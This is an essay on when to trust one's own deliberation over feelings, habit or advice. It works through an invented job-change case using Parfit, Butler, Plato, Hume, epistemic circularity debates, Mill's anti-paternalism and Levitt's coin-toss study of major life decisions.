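# Trusting one's own judgement, and how much authority to give deliberation

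## Judgement, interests and authority

People decide what to do by weighing reasons, acting on a feeling, repeating what they did last time, copying those around them, or asking someone who knows more. These methods usually agree, or the decision is too minor for a disagreement to matter. When they conflict over something important, a person needs some view about which to follow, and philosophers have argued about this since Plato. The debate spans ethics (what is good for a person), the theory of knowledge (which faculties a person can rely on) and decision theory (how to choose given one's beliefs and aims). Psychologists have added experiments on how well people know their own minds.

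### The job case

An invented case illustrates the conflict. Ruth has worked for nine years as an engineer at a water company. A friend offers her a place in a small workshop that restores pianos, at about half the pay. She takes two weeks to decide and writes down every consideration she can think of. Her reasons to stay are the salary, the pension, colleagues she likes and evenings free for her two children. Her reasons to leave are the interest of the restoration work and the chance to learn a craft. She gives each reason a rough weight and adds them up, and staying comes out well ahead. But she has felt uneasy about her job for most of a year, especially on Sunday evenings. Finishing the list has not eased the feeling, and she cannot connect it with anything she wrote down. When she pictures herself at the same desk at sixty, she wants to leave.

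Ruth's method has a well-known precedent. In 1772 the chemist Joseph Priestley asked Benjamin Franklin for advice about an offer of employment from Lord Shelburne. In *Benjamin Franklin's 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley*, Franklin said he knew too little of the circumstances to advise him what to decide, but he told him how to decide. Franklin thought such cases are hard mainly because people never have all the reasons for and against in mind at once. Different reasons come to mind at different times, and a person's inclination shifts with them. He recommended drawing a line down the middle of half a sheet of paper and listing the reasons for on one side and the reasons against on the other.

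A *judgement* is a person's verdict on what is true or what to do, however they reached it. *Deliberation* is the conscious, explicit weighing of reasons that ends in a judgement. Ruth deliberated when she made her list, and her judgement was "I should stay". It is also her *best judgement*, the verdict she reaches after weighing everything she takes to be relevant.

A person can also reach a judgement without deliberating. An *intuition* is a verdict that arrives without any steps the person could report, as when an experienced nurse thinks a patient is getting worse before any reading has changed. An *emotion* need not contain a verdict. Ruth's unease is a felt response to her situation and a pull towards getting out of it. If she concluded from it that she ought to leave, that conclusion would be a judgement. Out of *habit*, the tendency to go on as before, she would stay in her job without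 considering whether to leave. She might do the same out of *custom*, the settled practice of the people around her, if everyone in her family stayed with one employer for life. *Advice* is another person's view of what she should do. All of these, including deliberation, are *guides*, meaning sources that a person may act on.

The advice "trust your own judgement" is therefore less clear than it sounds. Ruth could take it to mean that she should follow her list, or equally that she should follow whatever verdict she reaches after giving the unease some weight.

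### What would count as choosing well

Whether a guide serves Ruth depends on her *interests*, meaning what makes her life go well *for her*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates what is good for a person from what is morally good. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for those who receive it, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. If the water company's customers badly need Ruth's skills, she may have a reason to stay that is not based on her interests.

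Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of interests into three kinds, which philosophers still use. To see how the theories differ, suppose Ruth stays and her next twenty years are easy, a little dull and mostly pleasant. In the workshop she would have had money worries, long hours and more bad days than good. Suppose too that she wants the workshop most for her life as a whole, and would still want it if she knew fully how both lives would go.

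On a *hedonistic* theory, the best life for someone is the happiest one. Jeremy Bentham's simple version counts only the duration and intensity of pleasures and pains, so on that version Ruth chose well. Parfit thought this version rested on a mistake, because the pleasures of drinking when thirsty, reading a tragedy and solving a problem share no distinctive quality. Their common feature is that the person wants them while having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being comfortably confused. On Parfit's revised hedonism, thinking in torment was the better state for him. If Ruth would have preferred the strain of the workshop, as an experience, to the ease of the office, a hedonist of this kind would say she chose badly.

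Either way, only experiences count, and many philosophers find that hard to accept. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing they were plugged in. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake. If nobody ever used Ruth's safety calculations and she never found out, a hedonist would see no loss to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing hedonism on this ground alone, because a hedonist can answer that people get more pleasure when they value activities for their own sake. That would explain the intuition against plugging in without making it true.

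According to *desire-fulfilment* theories, a person's life goes better when their desires are fulfilled, even if they never feel the result. Parfit describes meeting a stranger with what people believe to be a fatal disease, wanting him to recover, and never learning that he did. It is not plausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, so he restricts the theory to desires about one's own life. He then uses a case of addiction to ask how these desires should be added up. Someone injects you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful, but that gives you a very strong desire for another dose every morning. You can always satisfy this desire. If only the strength and number of satisfied desires mattered, the injection would have made your life better. Parfit concludes that the theory should be based on *global* preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large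 part of it. By that measure Ruth chose badly, though a simple sum might have favoured staying, since the office satisfied thousands of small daily wishes.

The preference must also be informed. The Stanford entry describes a young man raised from early childhood to be a monk, who turns down life as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what either would be like. His choice is weak evidence of his interests. Ruth, who has never restored a piano, is in a similar but less extreme position.

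*Objective list* theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes rational activity, developing one's abilities, knowledge, awareness of true beauty, and having children and being a good parent. The workshop would have developed Ruth's abilities, and the office gave her evenings with her children, so two people who agree on the list could still disagree about her choice if they rank these goods differently. Some philosophers prefer a hybrid view, in which such goods benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them.

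A desire theorist and a list theorist may agree about Ruth and disagree about someone else. John Rawls imagined a gifted mathematician who, fully informed, wants above all to count blades of grass. If the mathematician really wants this, a desire theorist has to accept that counting grass may be the best life available, but a list theorist need not. Even when the two agree that deception is bad for Ruth, they disagree about why. The desire theorist thinks it is bad for her because she does not want it, while the list theorist thinks its being bad for her explains why she does not want it.

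Ruth's later feelings about her choice won't show whether it was the better one either. Parfit considers an evening when he stays at home with *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. He might also never have regretted going to the party. If a lack of regret proved that a choice was the better one, each option would be better than the other, which is impossible. He would have to compare how glad he is that he stayed at home with how glad he would have been if he had gone to the party, which he never did. People who say that a big decision "worked out" are usually relying only on their lack of regret.

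Some choices are still clear, since a job that left Ruth ill, friendless and idle would be bad for her on any of these theories. But where the theories differ, nobody can say how often a guide gets things right without first saying what counts as right.

### Power and authority

A guide's *reliability* is how often it is right, its *influence* is how strongly it moves a person, and its *authority* is its standing to settle what the person should believe or do. A retired lawyer in the public gallery of a courtroom may pick the correct outcome more often than the judge, and a crowd outside may frighten the defendant more than either of them, but only the judge's ruling settles what the defendant owes.

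The classic statement of the contrast between influence and authority is in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, first published in 1726 by the Anglican preacher Butler. Butler was answering the view that people follow their nature by acting on whatever principle is strongest in them at the time, so that the ambitious and the dissolute obey their nature just as the virtuous do. He replied that an animal lured into a trap by bait acts according to its nature, but a man who foresees the same ruin and rushes into it for a moment's gratification acts against his, even though he too follows his strongest desire.

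Butler then argues that the man's action is unnatural because of the kind of principle he overrode, which Butler calls cool self-love, a reflective concern for one's own interest. Going against a part of himself can't be what made it unnatural, since restraint would have gone against his appetite. Nor can going against his strongest desire, since he followed it. Self-love ranks above passion whichever of them a person acts on. Butler makes the same case for conscience, the faculty by which people approve or disapprove of their own motives and actions. He calls it usurpation when passion defeats conscience, and writes of conscience that "had it power, as it has manifest authority, it would absolutely govern the world". In the next sermon he compares human nature to a civil constitution, in which various powers stand under one supreme authority.

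His ranking has met serious objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy* sets out one from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. If the rules of conscience are reasonable in themselves, conscience adds no authority of its own, and if they are not, they are the orders of an arbitrary power. It is also circular to say that living according to nature is reasonable and that living according to reason is natural. Interpreters also disagree about whether the argument works without the premise that God designed human beings for virtue.

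The distinction can survive even if the ranking does not. The strength of Ruth's unease and the ease with which she can ignore her list do not show which she should follow. Butler's argument does not show that she should follow the list either, because he places concern for one's interest as a whole above passion, and a feeling that has lasted a year may be evidence about that interest.

Butler did not think that authority guarantees accuracy in practice. He also preached on self-deceit, and held that people who think they are entirely in the right are almost always deceiving themselves.

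### Reason as ruler and reason as servant

Plato argues in the fourth book of the *Republic* that reason should rule the soul. He begins by arguing that the soul has parts. The same part of a thing cannot act in opposite ways towards the same object at the same time. But a thirsty man sometimes refuses to drink, so one part of him must pull him towards the water while another holds him back. Plato calls these parts appetite and reason. He adds a third part, spirit, which is the seat of anger and pride. A man called Leontius was furious with himself for wanting to look at some corpses he was passing, which shows that anger can oppose desire. Spirit is also distinct from reason, because young children have plenty of spirit before they have any reason.

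Plato says reason ought to govern because it is wise, is responsible for the whole soul, and knows what benefits each part and all of them together. Spirit should be its ally. In *Republic, Book IV, 443b-445a*, he describes injustice as a kind of civil war in which a part of the soul that is naturally fit to serve the ruling part as a slave tries to rule instead. Unlike Butler, Plato bases reason's authority on what it knows, which gives its claim to rule a definite basis but also leaves it open to challenge. If Ruth's deliberation has missed something that matters to her, its claim to rule is correspondingly weaker. The proof that reason and appetite are distinct does not show that reason has the knowledge Plato attributes to it.

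David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, attacks a view that Mattey, in a commentary with the same title, traces back to Plato and the Stoics. Hume reversed Plato's image of reason ruling the passions: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Reason, in his narrow sense, works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. Neither activity moves anyone who does not already care about the result. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts. Hume infers that reason, which cannot start an action by itself, cannot hold one back either, because only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse.

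Hume also argues that a passion cannot conflict with truth because, unlike a belief, it does not represent the world. People may call a passion unreasonable only when it depends on a false belief about what exists or when they choose means that will not achieve their end. Once they correct the mistake, the passion stops, as when someone no longer longs for a fruit after learning that it tastes bad. In all other cases, the understanding can neither justify nor condemn a passion. Hume says it is not contrary to reason for someone to prefer what they admit is their own lesser good.

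On Hume's account, what feels to Ruth like reason is partly a calm passion, such as the wish for security, which people mistake for reason because it causes little disturbance. Her list set out the consequences of each choice, but how much weight she gave them depended on what she cares about. If her unease depends on a false belief, for instance that the company is about to close, she can expect it to go away once she checks, but if it doesn't depend on a mistake, it isn't contrary to reason.

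Hume's first argument concerns only influence. Butler could accept that only passions move people and still ask which passion has the right to prevail. Hume's second argument does bear on authority, because if passions cannot be true or false, reason has no ground of its own for overruling them. But this argument depends on his claim that a passion represents nothing. Ruth's unease is a difficult case for that claim, because it seems to be about her job and to present the job as wrong for her.

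### Reliability, priority and finality

Ruth's case raises three questions. The first, about reliability, is how well her own judgement serves her interests, however she reaches it. The second, about priority, is whether deliberation should prevail when it conflicts with another guide. The third, about finality, is whether any guide can have *final authority*, which means that no other guide may overrule or revise it. The same question applies to any *decision procedure*, a rule or method that takes a person's beliefs and goals and returns a choice. Can a guide or procedure have final authority even over whether it is itself sound and whether its goals are worth having?

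Whether deliberation is reliable and whether it deserves priority are separate questions. Suppose Ruth reviews ten large decisions and finds that her lists favoured the right choice in seven. That is a respectable record, but to know whether lists should take priority, she also needs to know how often her feelings favoured the right choice in the same decisions, and whether lists work better for decisions about money and feelings for decisions about people. Deliberation could also deserve priority despite a poor record, if every alternative did worse.

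A judgement can take priority without being final. A trial court's ruling overrides the parties' opinions, but a court of appeal can still reverse it. Similarly, Ruth might trust her lists over her passing moods but still recheck the weights she assigned after a year of unease.

A good record would not give Ruth's lists final authority either, because she scored that record using an idea of a good decision that did not come from the lists. She decided how much the salary should count before she did the sum, so she cannot use the total to show that this weight was right. If she made a second list to choose the weights, she would have to weight the items on that list too. Even if no guide has final authority, her lists could still be right seven times in ten, and she could have good reason to trust them over a bad mood.

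## Why some trust in oneself is unavoidable

To score her past lists, Ruth had to remember ten decisions and judge how each had turned out. If she doubted her memory, she could look up old letters, but then she would be relying on her eyes and on her understanding of what she read. She has to use some faculty of her own for any check she makes. Several philosophers conclude that nobody can inquire into anything without trusting themselves further than they can prove they should.

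### The circularity argument

The argument has five steps.

1. To show that their faculties (perception, memory, reasoning and so on) are reliable, a person has to give reasons.
2. People can find and weigh reasons only by using their faculties.
3. Every defence of the faculties therefore takes for granted that at least some of them work.
4. A defence that takes this for granted is not independent, so it cannot replace trust in the faculties.
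5. All inquiry uses the faculties, so anyone who inquires relies on them without independent proof.

This reliance is *self-trust*.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, worked through the third step for the senses. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Someone else can check by looking, but then they rely on their own senses. They could set up a camera, but someone has to look at the photographs. Even if a theory of ecology could be used to work out where the goldfinch was, as astronomers worked out the position of Neptune, the theory would rest on observations. People who rely on their senses can predict events and agree with one another, but this isn't independent evidence that the senses are reliable, because they find out that a prediction came true by looking and that others agree by listening.

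Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that same source. He thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, but he did not claim to have proved it, and he left open whether pure reason could show that the senses are reliable. Some self-trust is unavoidable even if these sources are not all basic. Zagzebski (2013) points out in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* that no one can test all their faculties together without using at least one of them. Someone who used pure reason to show that the senses are reliable would still be trusting reason.

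The fourth step is more open to dispute. An argument is *logically* circular if its conclusion is among its premises. Alston's examples have a different fault, which he calls *epistemic circularity*. Suppose someone collects a large sample of beliefs based on the senses, finds that 97% are true, and infers that the senses are reliable. The claim that the senses are reliable is not among the premises, but the person used the senses to establish each premise. Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion. According to *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. If the senses are reliable, the premises are justified, and so is the conclusion.

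### The crystal-ball objection

Alston points out a problem with this argument in a later passage, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes. A crystal-ball gazer can argue in the same way, since if the ball is reliable, its own record will show that it is. People ask whether a source is reliable to separate sources they can trust from sources they can't, and an argument that can be made for either kind doesn't help them do that. Thomas Reid had compared this kind of reasoning to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

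One reply is that an argument can justify a belief without being able to persuade anyone who doubts it. A sceptic about the ball will also doubt every premise that came from the ball, but the argument might still give justification to someone whose source is reliable. Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne suggests that such arguments have a fault besides failing to persuade sceptics. Roxanne's car has an accurate petrol gauge, but she has no evidence that it is accurate. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. She seems to have learned nothing about the gauge, even though nobody has questioned it and there is no one to persuade. Vogel takes this as a reason to reject reliabilism.

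The obvious remedy, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, would leave them unable to know anything. They would need a second source to check the first and a third to check the second, and because they have only so many sources, they would eventually return to one they had already used. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that no fully satisfactory solution exists. Alston also tried to defend our sources of belief on practical grounds, but *Circularity and Stability* (1998) argues that this fails too.

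A more modest reply is that the crystal-ball gazer's position differs from the ordinary person's because she has other faculties, and needs her eyes even to consult the ball. She can write down what it predicts and wait to see whether it happens. Roxanne can likewise test her gauge by driving until the tank runs dry. Zagzebski writes that "a circular test is better than no test", because people check memory against sight, and sight against what others tell them, and many beliefs fail these checks. A source checked only against itself, as Roxanne checked her gauge, cannot fail.

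Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, uses the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. No one can form beliefs without using their faculties, so using them cannot be wrong. This permission does not extend to consulting a crystal ball, which people can do without. Fricker adds that the permission is weak, because it gives nobody evidence that their eyes work.

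The same reasoning justifies very little of Ruth's trust in herself. She cannot stop using memory and reason altogether, but she could stop making lists. Her lists are more like the gauge than like her eyes, so she should trust them only as far as their record supports.

### Foley's test

In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), Foley asks how far it is reasonable to trust oneself when no independent defence of that trust is available. He argues that recent attempts to provide one repeat a mistake of Descartes, who tried to prove that God exists and would not let people be wrong about what they cannot doubt. Even if nobody could doubt the proof, it could still be wrong, because people might be unable to doubt certain falsehoods. One recent attempt is Donald Davidson's argument that most of our beliefs must be true because the simplest ones are about whatever causes them. Foley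 replies that anyone who accepts this intricate argument is already trusting their ability to follow it.

He is also unconvinced by the charge that sceptics contradict themselves when they use reason to attack reason. A sceptic can assume for the sake of argument that our faculties are reliable, and then try to show that using them carefully produces evidence that they are not. This also shows why self-trust has limits, since people begin by trusting their faculties but may then find grounds to trust some of them less.

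Foley holds that a belief is rational if it would survive the believer's own most severe criticism. *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws*, in First Things, quotes him describing rationality as "living up to one's own deepest intellectual convictions and standards". Suppose Ruth dismisses her year-long unease as tiredness, although she thinks people ought to look into a feeling that lasts that long. She has not done enough by her own standards, so her belief that she is only tired fails Foley's test even if it is true.

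A person can also pass the test and be wrong about nearly everything. Foley accepts that a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a scientist, could be perfectly rational in his sense. A crystal-ball gazer whose deepest standards made the ball the final authority might pass as well. Fricker objects that Foley worries too little that honest reflection might count against a person's faculties. Foley discusses experiments in which people commit predictable fallacies, and concludes that people can and must learn to do better. That is reasonable advice for someone who has noticed the fallacy, but the test doesn't help someone who commits the same fallacy when scrutinizing the belief.

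### From self-trust to trust in others

If people may trust their own faculties without proof, it seems arbitrary to give other people's faculties no credit. Foley and Zagzebski argue that consistency requires some trust in others, and Fricker counts Keith Lehrer's 1997 work as a third argument of this kind.

Foley's version rests on the facts that people absorb most of their beliefs from parents, teachers and others around them, and that they have broadly similar intellectual equipment. Someone who trusts the opinions they formed with these influences and this equipment risks inconsistency if they give no weight to opinions others formed in the same way. Foley concludes that even a stranger's belief deserves credit until there is evidence against the belief or the believer.

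Zagzebski rejects the appeal to shared origins. Even if 90% of her beliefs came from a certain group of people, that group might have passed on mainly its true beliefs and kept many false ones to itself. She argues instead from the similarity of people's faculties. Her target is the *epistemic egoist*, who gives other people's beliefs no weight of their own. By using her own eyes and reasoning, the egoist will discover that many other people are reliable. If she still ignores them, she must care more about her own faculties than about the truth. Zagzebski thinks an egoist who does care about the truth has to go further than trusting people she has found to be reliable. The egoist trusted herself when she was trying hard to get things right, before she had any evidence that she succeeds, so she has no good reason to refuse the same trust to others who try as hard and are as well placed.

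Fricker agrees that if her own faculties are reliable, so are those of anyone who resembles her in the relevant respects, but she doubts that being human is enough. Normal human faculties make people reliable about mundane matters, such as whether there is a table in front of them. On the questions people actually ask each other, such as what happened at an important meeting or which laptop is the best value, accuracy depends on care, training and experience, which vary from person to person. Appealing to a shared upbringing would cover only people with similar backgrounds. Fricker trusts her doctor because she knows the doctor trained at an excellent medical school, and she has no diagnostic skill of her own to compare with the doctor's.

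The objection is a strong reason not to give strangers automatic credit on difficult questions. It is a weaker reason to reject the narrower point that Ruth cannot discount a view simply because it is someone else's. If her sister thinks Ruth has been unhappy for a year, that is some evidence that she has been, and its strength depends on how often they talk and how observant her sister is. Philosophers call it *preemption* when another person's verdict replaces one's own reasons, and whether Ruth should ever allow this needs a separate argument.

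### Trusting one's emotions

Zagzebski counts many emotions among the faculties a person has to trust. As with perception, there is no independent proof that they are reliable, but emotions that survive reflection have some internal support. Many beliefs, especially those that lead to action, also rest on emotions. She says she could not live a normal life without trusting her love, fear, admiration and indignation, though she has learned not to trust anger very much and does not trust jealousy at all.

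A critic may object that emotions exaggerate. Zagzebski answers that an exaggerated emotion can still be the right response, only too strong. This answer covers only some cases, because she grants that people fear many things that do not call for any fear. She also admits that the internal evidence for emotions is weaker and less consistent than the evidence for perception, memory and reasoning. The parity between emotions and perception is therefore a reason to take emotions into account, but not to trust them as much as perception.

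Zagzebski's extension depends on the premise that an emotion can fit or fail to fit its object, much as a belief can be true or false. She defends this premise in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), but Hume denied it when he said that a passion represents nothing. In her view, people detect a poor fit through *dissonance*, a clash between one state of mind and others, and then reflect on which to revise. On this account, Ruth's unease and her list are in dissonance, and neither automatically overrides the other.

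Four of Zagzebski's reviewers objected that there is more than one way to end a clash. They imagined a father who cannot bring himself to believe that his son has died in a war, and who could restore harmony by rejecting the evidence. Zagzebski replies that he would have to keep inventing reasons to distrust sources he has always trusted, and that he would then no longer be trying to find the truth. This reply works for the father because the evidence keeps arriving. Ruth's case is harder, since she could honestly try to get things right and still end the clash by discounting her unease or by changing the weights on her list.

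### What kind of trust it is

For Fricker, self-trust is fundamentally *reliance*: acting in a way that will turn out well only if one's faculties work properly. Trust between people can involve more. If you promise to water her garden, she may count on you to do it partly because you know she is counting on you. Faculties such as sight and memory have no such awareness. Fricker still calls this reliance trust because it goes beyond the evidence, as when someone fleeing a predator steps onto a rickety bridge because there is no other way across.

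Arguably, people can also trust themselves much as they trust a friend, which involves more than relying on their faculties. Someone who trusts a friend expects her to help because she cares, and holds her to a standard she can fail. People can take both attitudes to themselves. A student who wants to understand her subject may expect careful work of herself and feel that she has let herself down if she skims. A child who does the minimum of homework relies on the same memory and reasoning, but without either attitude. An account based on reliance alone also leaves out what people do with their faculties, such as the severe self-criticism that Foley asks for and the effort to get things right that Zagzebski asks for.

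Tanesini (2019), in *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust*, accommodates both accounts. People merely rely on their faculties, so someone whose memory fails may regret relying on it but cannot sensibly resent it. They also trust their own will to see an inquiry through, and can feel betrayed by themselves when it fails. A person can have one kind of self-trust without the other. The poet Giacomo Leopardi is said to have asked his tutors, as a child, to tie him to his chair because he did not trust himself to stay there, though he had no doubts about his intellect.

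Tanesini adds another component, feelings of certainty and doubt. A traveller clearly remembers putting her passport in her bag and believes her memory is sound, but she keeps checking because she doesn't feel that the question is settled. Tanesini argues that deliberation cannot always replace this feeling. If a person had to deliberate to decide whether she had enough evidence, she would then have to deliberate about whether she had enough evidence for that decision, and so on without end. Ruth stopped adding to her list when it felt complete, so her deliberation already depended on a feeling. Such feelings can mislead. Statements tend to seem truer when they are easy to read, and changing the font can be enough to produce this effect.

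Self-trust can be healthy or unhealthy. Tanesini describes the healthy form as confident optimism, in which people rely on their abilities, admit their limits and treat doubt as a reason to improve. Arrogant people feel superior and take criticism as an insult. Timid people expect to fail and think nothing can be done about it, while servile people adopt the opinions of those they want to please.

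Tanesini traces these forms to kinds of self-esteem, which psychologists measure directly with questionnaires and indirectly with tests such as how much people like the first letter of their name. People who score high on both have *secure* self-esteem, and they persist longer at difficult tasks. She links arrogance to *defensive* self-esteem, which is high on questionnaires and low on the indirect tests. People with this pattern prefer to compare themselves with low achievers, and often avoid preparing for a hard task so that they can blame failure on lack of effort. She links timidity and servility to the reverse pattern, *damaged* self-esteem. People with it compare themselves with those they consider better, and attribute their successes to luck.

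The evidence for these links is at most suggestive. The indirect tests correlate poorly with one another, and the studies measured self-esteem rather than trust in one's intellect, so Tanesini largely makes that connection herself. She also notes that people with damaged self-esteem seem to respond well to encouragement, which does not fit the resignation she attributes to the timid.

If she is broadly right, though, Foley's test will work badly for the people who most need it. An arrogant man tests his opinion of himself by comparing himself with people he can easily outdo, so the opinion passes and he grows more confident. A timid woman's sound opinions fail the test because she feels no evidence is enough. Both need other people to correct them. Zagzebski makes the same point about prejudice, which people often cannot see in themselves and outsiders are most likely to reveal. Correction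 by others is less help to servile people, who already defer too easily.

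## Whether people are the best judges of their own interests

If arrogant, timid or prejudiced people need others to correct them, somebody has to decide when the correction is right. John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher and economist, gave the best-known argument for leaving that decision to the person whose life it is.

### Mill's argument

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill asks when society may overrule an adult about something that affects only that adult. Part of his answer concerns who is likely to judge better.

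1. People care more about their own well-being than anyone else does, except perhaps those who are strongly attached to them.
2. Even the most ordinary person has far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else has.
3. When society overrules someone, it has to rely on general assumptions about what is good for people. These may be false, and outsiders may misapply even the true ones.
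4. Society will therefore often interfere wrongly, and in the wrong place.
5. So on matters that concern only themselves, people should have the last word.

Mill's argument is comparative, so he can accept that people make bad decisions as long as those who would overrule them would do worse. He also thinks that letting others force a person to do what they consider good for him is a greater evil than any mistakes the person is likely to make against their advice. This separate reason for his conclusion could hold even if the claims about caring and knowledge turned out to be weak.

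Mill concludes that other people may not force Ruth's choices in her own affairs. They may advise her, warn her and press their opinions on her uninvited, but she is "the final judge". That puts her judgement above theirs without determining whether she should follow her list or her unease.

Mill also limits the argument to adults of ordinary understanding. If a man runs up debts or can no longer support his family, his conduct is no longer his business alone, so Ruth's decision to halve her pay would fall outside the argument if it left her unable to provide for her children. In a later chapter, Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A bystander may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him go, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing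 is worth the risk. Mill makes an exception for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too agitated or absorbed to think.

### Whether people care most about their own good

Mill calls each person the one "most interested" in their own well-being, which could mean that they have the most at stake or that they care the most. Ruth has the most at stake in her choice of job, because she will spend her days doing it. But a man with severe depression may care less about his future than his sister does, and many parents care more about their children than about themselves. A mother who gives up her career to look after a sick child may know that she is choosing a harder life, so her choice is poor evidence of what is best for her. If Ruth gave weight to her free evenings for her children's sake, the total on her list doesn't measure her own interests either.

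Caring about a question gives people a reason to think hard about it but also a reason to avoid bad news, so it doesn't always make them accurate. A man who is terrified of cancer may put off seeing a doctor about a lump, and an insurance clerk who has never met him may estimate his life expectancy better than he does.

Mill's claim that people care most about their own well-being works better as a warning about those who decide for others, because indifference or distaste gives a person no reason to decide well for someone else. He complains that the public often disregards the good of the people it interferes with and considers only its own tastes. Someone who finds gambling disgusting, for example, may sincerely believe that he wants to ban it for the gamblers' sake.

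Mill says that people have better *means* of knowing their own feelings and circumstances, but they can still get them wrong. Only Ruth feels her unease, yet she hasn't been able to find its cause, and people make many mistakes about their own motives. Even if she understood her present feelings completely, she would still have to predict how she would feel in a workshop where she has never worked.

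### Levitt's coin tosses

It is hard to test whether people make good decisions about jobs and marriages, because researchers can't order a random half of a group to resign or divorce. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, partly got round this with a website, opened in January 2013, where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. They could pick a question from a menu or write their own, and they made 22,511 usable tosses over about a year. Among the decisions that a separate group of people rated as important in life, the most popular was "Should I quit my job?", with 2,186 tosses.

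Before the toss, participants rated their happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. About 30% also named a friend or relative whom Levitt could survey. Depending on the toss, the site told participants either to make the change within two months or to leave things as they were for at least that long. Levitt surveyed them after two months and again after six.

If everyone had ignored the coin, about half would have acted in line with it by chance. After two months, about 63% had done so. On important decisions the figure was about 56% at both surveys, a smaller effect but a striking one for questions such as whether to leave a partner. Participants also predicted their own behaviour poorly. Of those who had said they were certain to make a change, only about 80% had made it after two months, even when the site told them to.

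According to the standard economic theory of choice, the coin should have made no difference to how happy people were. People who cannot choose between two options, whom Levitt calls *marginal*, presumably expect the two to be about equally good. If they are right on average, those the coin pushes towards one option should end up no happier than those it pushes towards the other. Chance alone decided who was told to change, so the people told to change and the people told not to should have been alike at the start. Simply comparing the happiness of people who made changes with that of people who did not could mislead, because those who made changes were younger and less likely to be married.

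After six months, people told to make an important change were about 11 percentage points more likely to have made it than people told not to, and Levitt's figures imply that they were also about a quarter of a point happier on a ten-point scale. Most people would have acted the same way whatever the coin showed. If the toss affected happiness only by changing what people did, the whole difference must come from the 11% or so whose decision it changed, and their average gain must have been much more than a quarter of a point. Levitt therefore divides the difference in happiness by the difference in behaviour, which gives a gain of 2.15 points for people who made an important change because of the coin. The standard error is 0.65, so the true gain could plausibly be between about 0.9 and 3.4 points. At two months the estimate was 0.55, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and for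 less important decisions there was no measurable effect at either survey.

In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt drew from this the rule of thumb that people who can't decide should choose the change. The evidence for such a broad rule is thin. Quitting a job and ending a relationship were the only important decisions that individually showed a clear effect at six months. The estimate for quitting was 5.2 points on a ten-point scale, which is hard to believe, with a standard error of 2.3. The estimate for going back to school was almost zero and the one for having a child was slightly negative, though both are very uncertain.

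The participants were also unusual. Most had come through *Freakonomics* and its social media, they tended to be young, male and highly educated, and all were willing to toss a coin over their problem. Many dropped out or had not reached their second survey when the project ended, so the six-month estimate for important decisions rests on 2,874 responses. People who had followed the coin were more likely to reply, which Levitt calculates could account for 25 to 30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months. The happiness result would be false if happy people told to change, and unhappy people told to stay, were especially likely to reply, but he found no sign of that among participants whose friends had also answered.

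Another weakness is that the study relies on self-reports, and people who have left a partner may want to believe they did the right thing. When Levitt compared people who had made a change with people who had not, ratings by participants' friends showed about the same gap in happiness as the participants' own ratings. But too few friends replied for him to repeat the coin-based calculation with their ratings.

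Even if the happiness result is right, people may not have chosen badly. Someone might be undecided about leaving his marriage because he expects that he would be happier alone but his children would be worse off. If he leaves because of the coin toss and is happier, that is what he expected. On a desire-fulfilment or objective list theory of well-being, happiness after six months is also only part of what matters.

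Levitt's result is still some evidence against Mill's fourth step. If it holds up, a stranger who knew only that these people were undecided could have improved many of their lives by telling them to leave. That advice would have rested on the kind of general assumption Mill distrusted. But the result applies only to people who are close to undecided. Ruth's list puts staying well ahead, which suggests she isn't one of them, although her year of unease suggests she may be closer to undecided than the total implies.

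### Predicting one's own feelings

One possible reason people stay too long is that they expect leaving to hurt more than it does. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert have studied such predictions, known as *affective forecasting*, for decades. People usually know whether an event will feel good or bad, and life would be difficult if they didn't, as Wilson and Gilbert (2003) point out in *Affective Forecasting*. But they commonly misjudge how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

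Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give examples of people overestimating how much an event will affect their happiness, an error they call the *impact bias*. Students overestimated how happy they would be in a desirable dormitory and how unhappy in an undesirable one. People overestimated how miserable they would be two months after a relationship ended. Young academics overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after failing to get tenure (a permanent post). Wilson and Gilbert think the error has two main causes. People forget that other things will happen to them besides the event they are imagining, and they underestimate how good they are at making the best of a disappointment.

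Exaggerated fear of a break-up could explain why Levitt's participants gained from leaving. But he didn't ask them to predict their feelings, and the impact bias can also give people a reason to leave too soon, as when they exaggerate how wonderful a new job would be.

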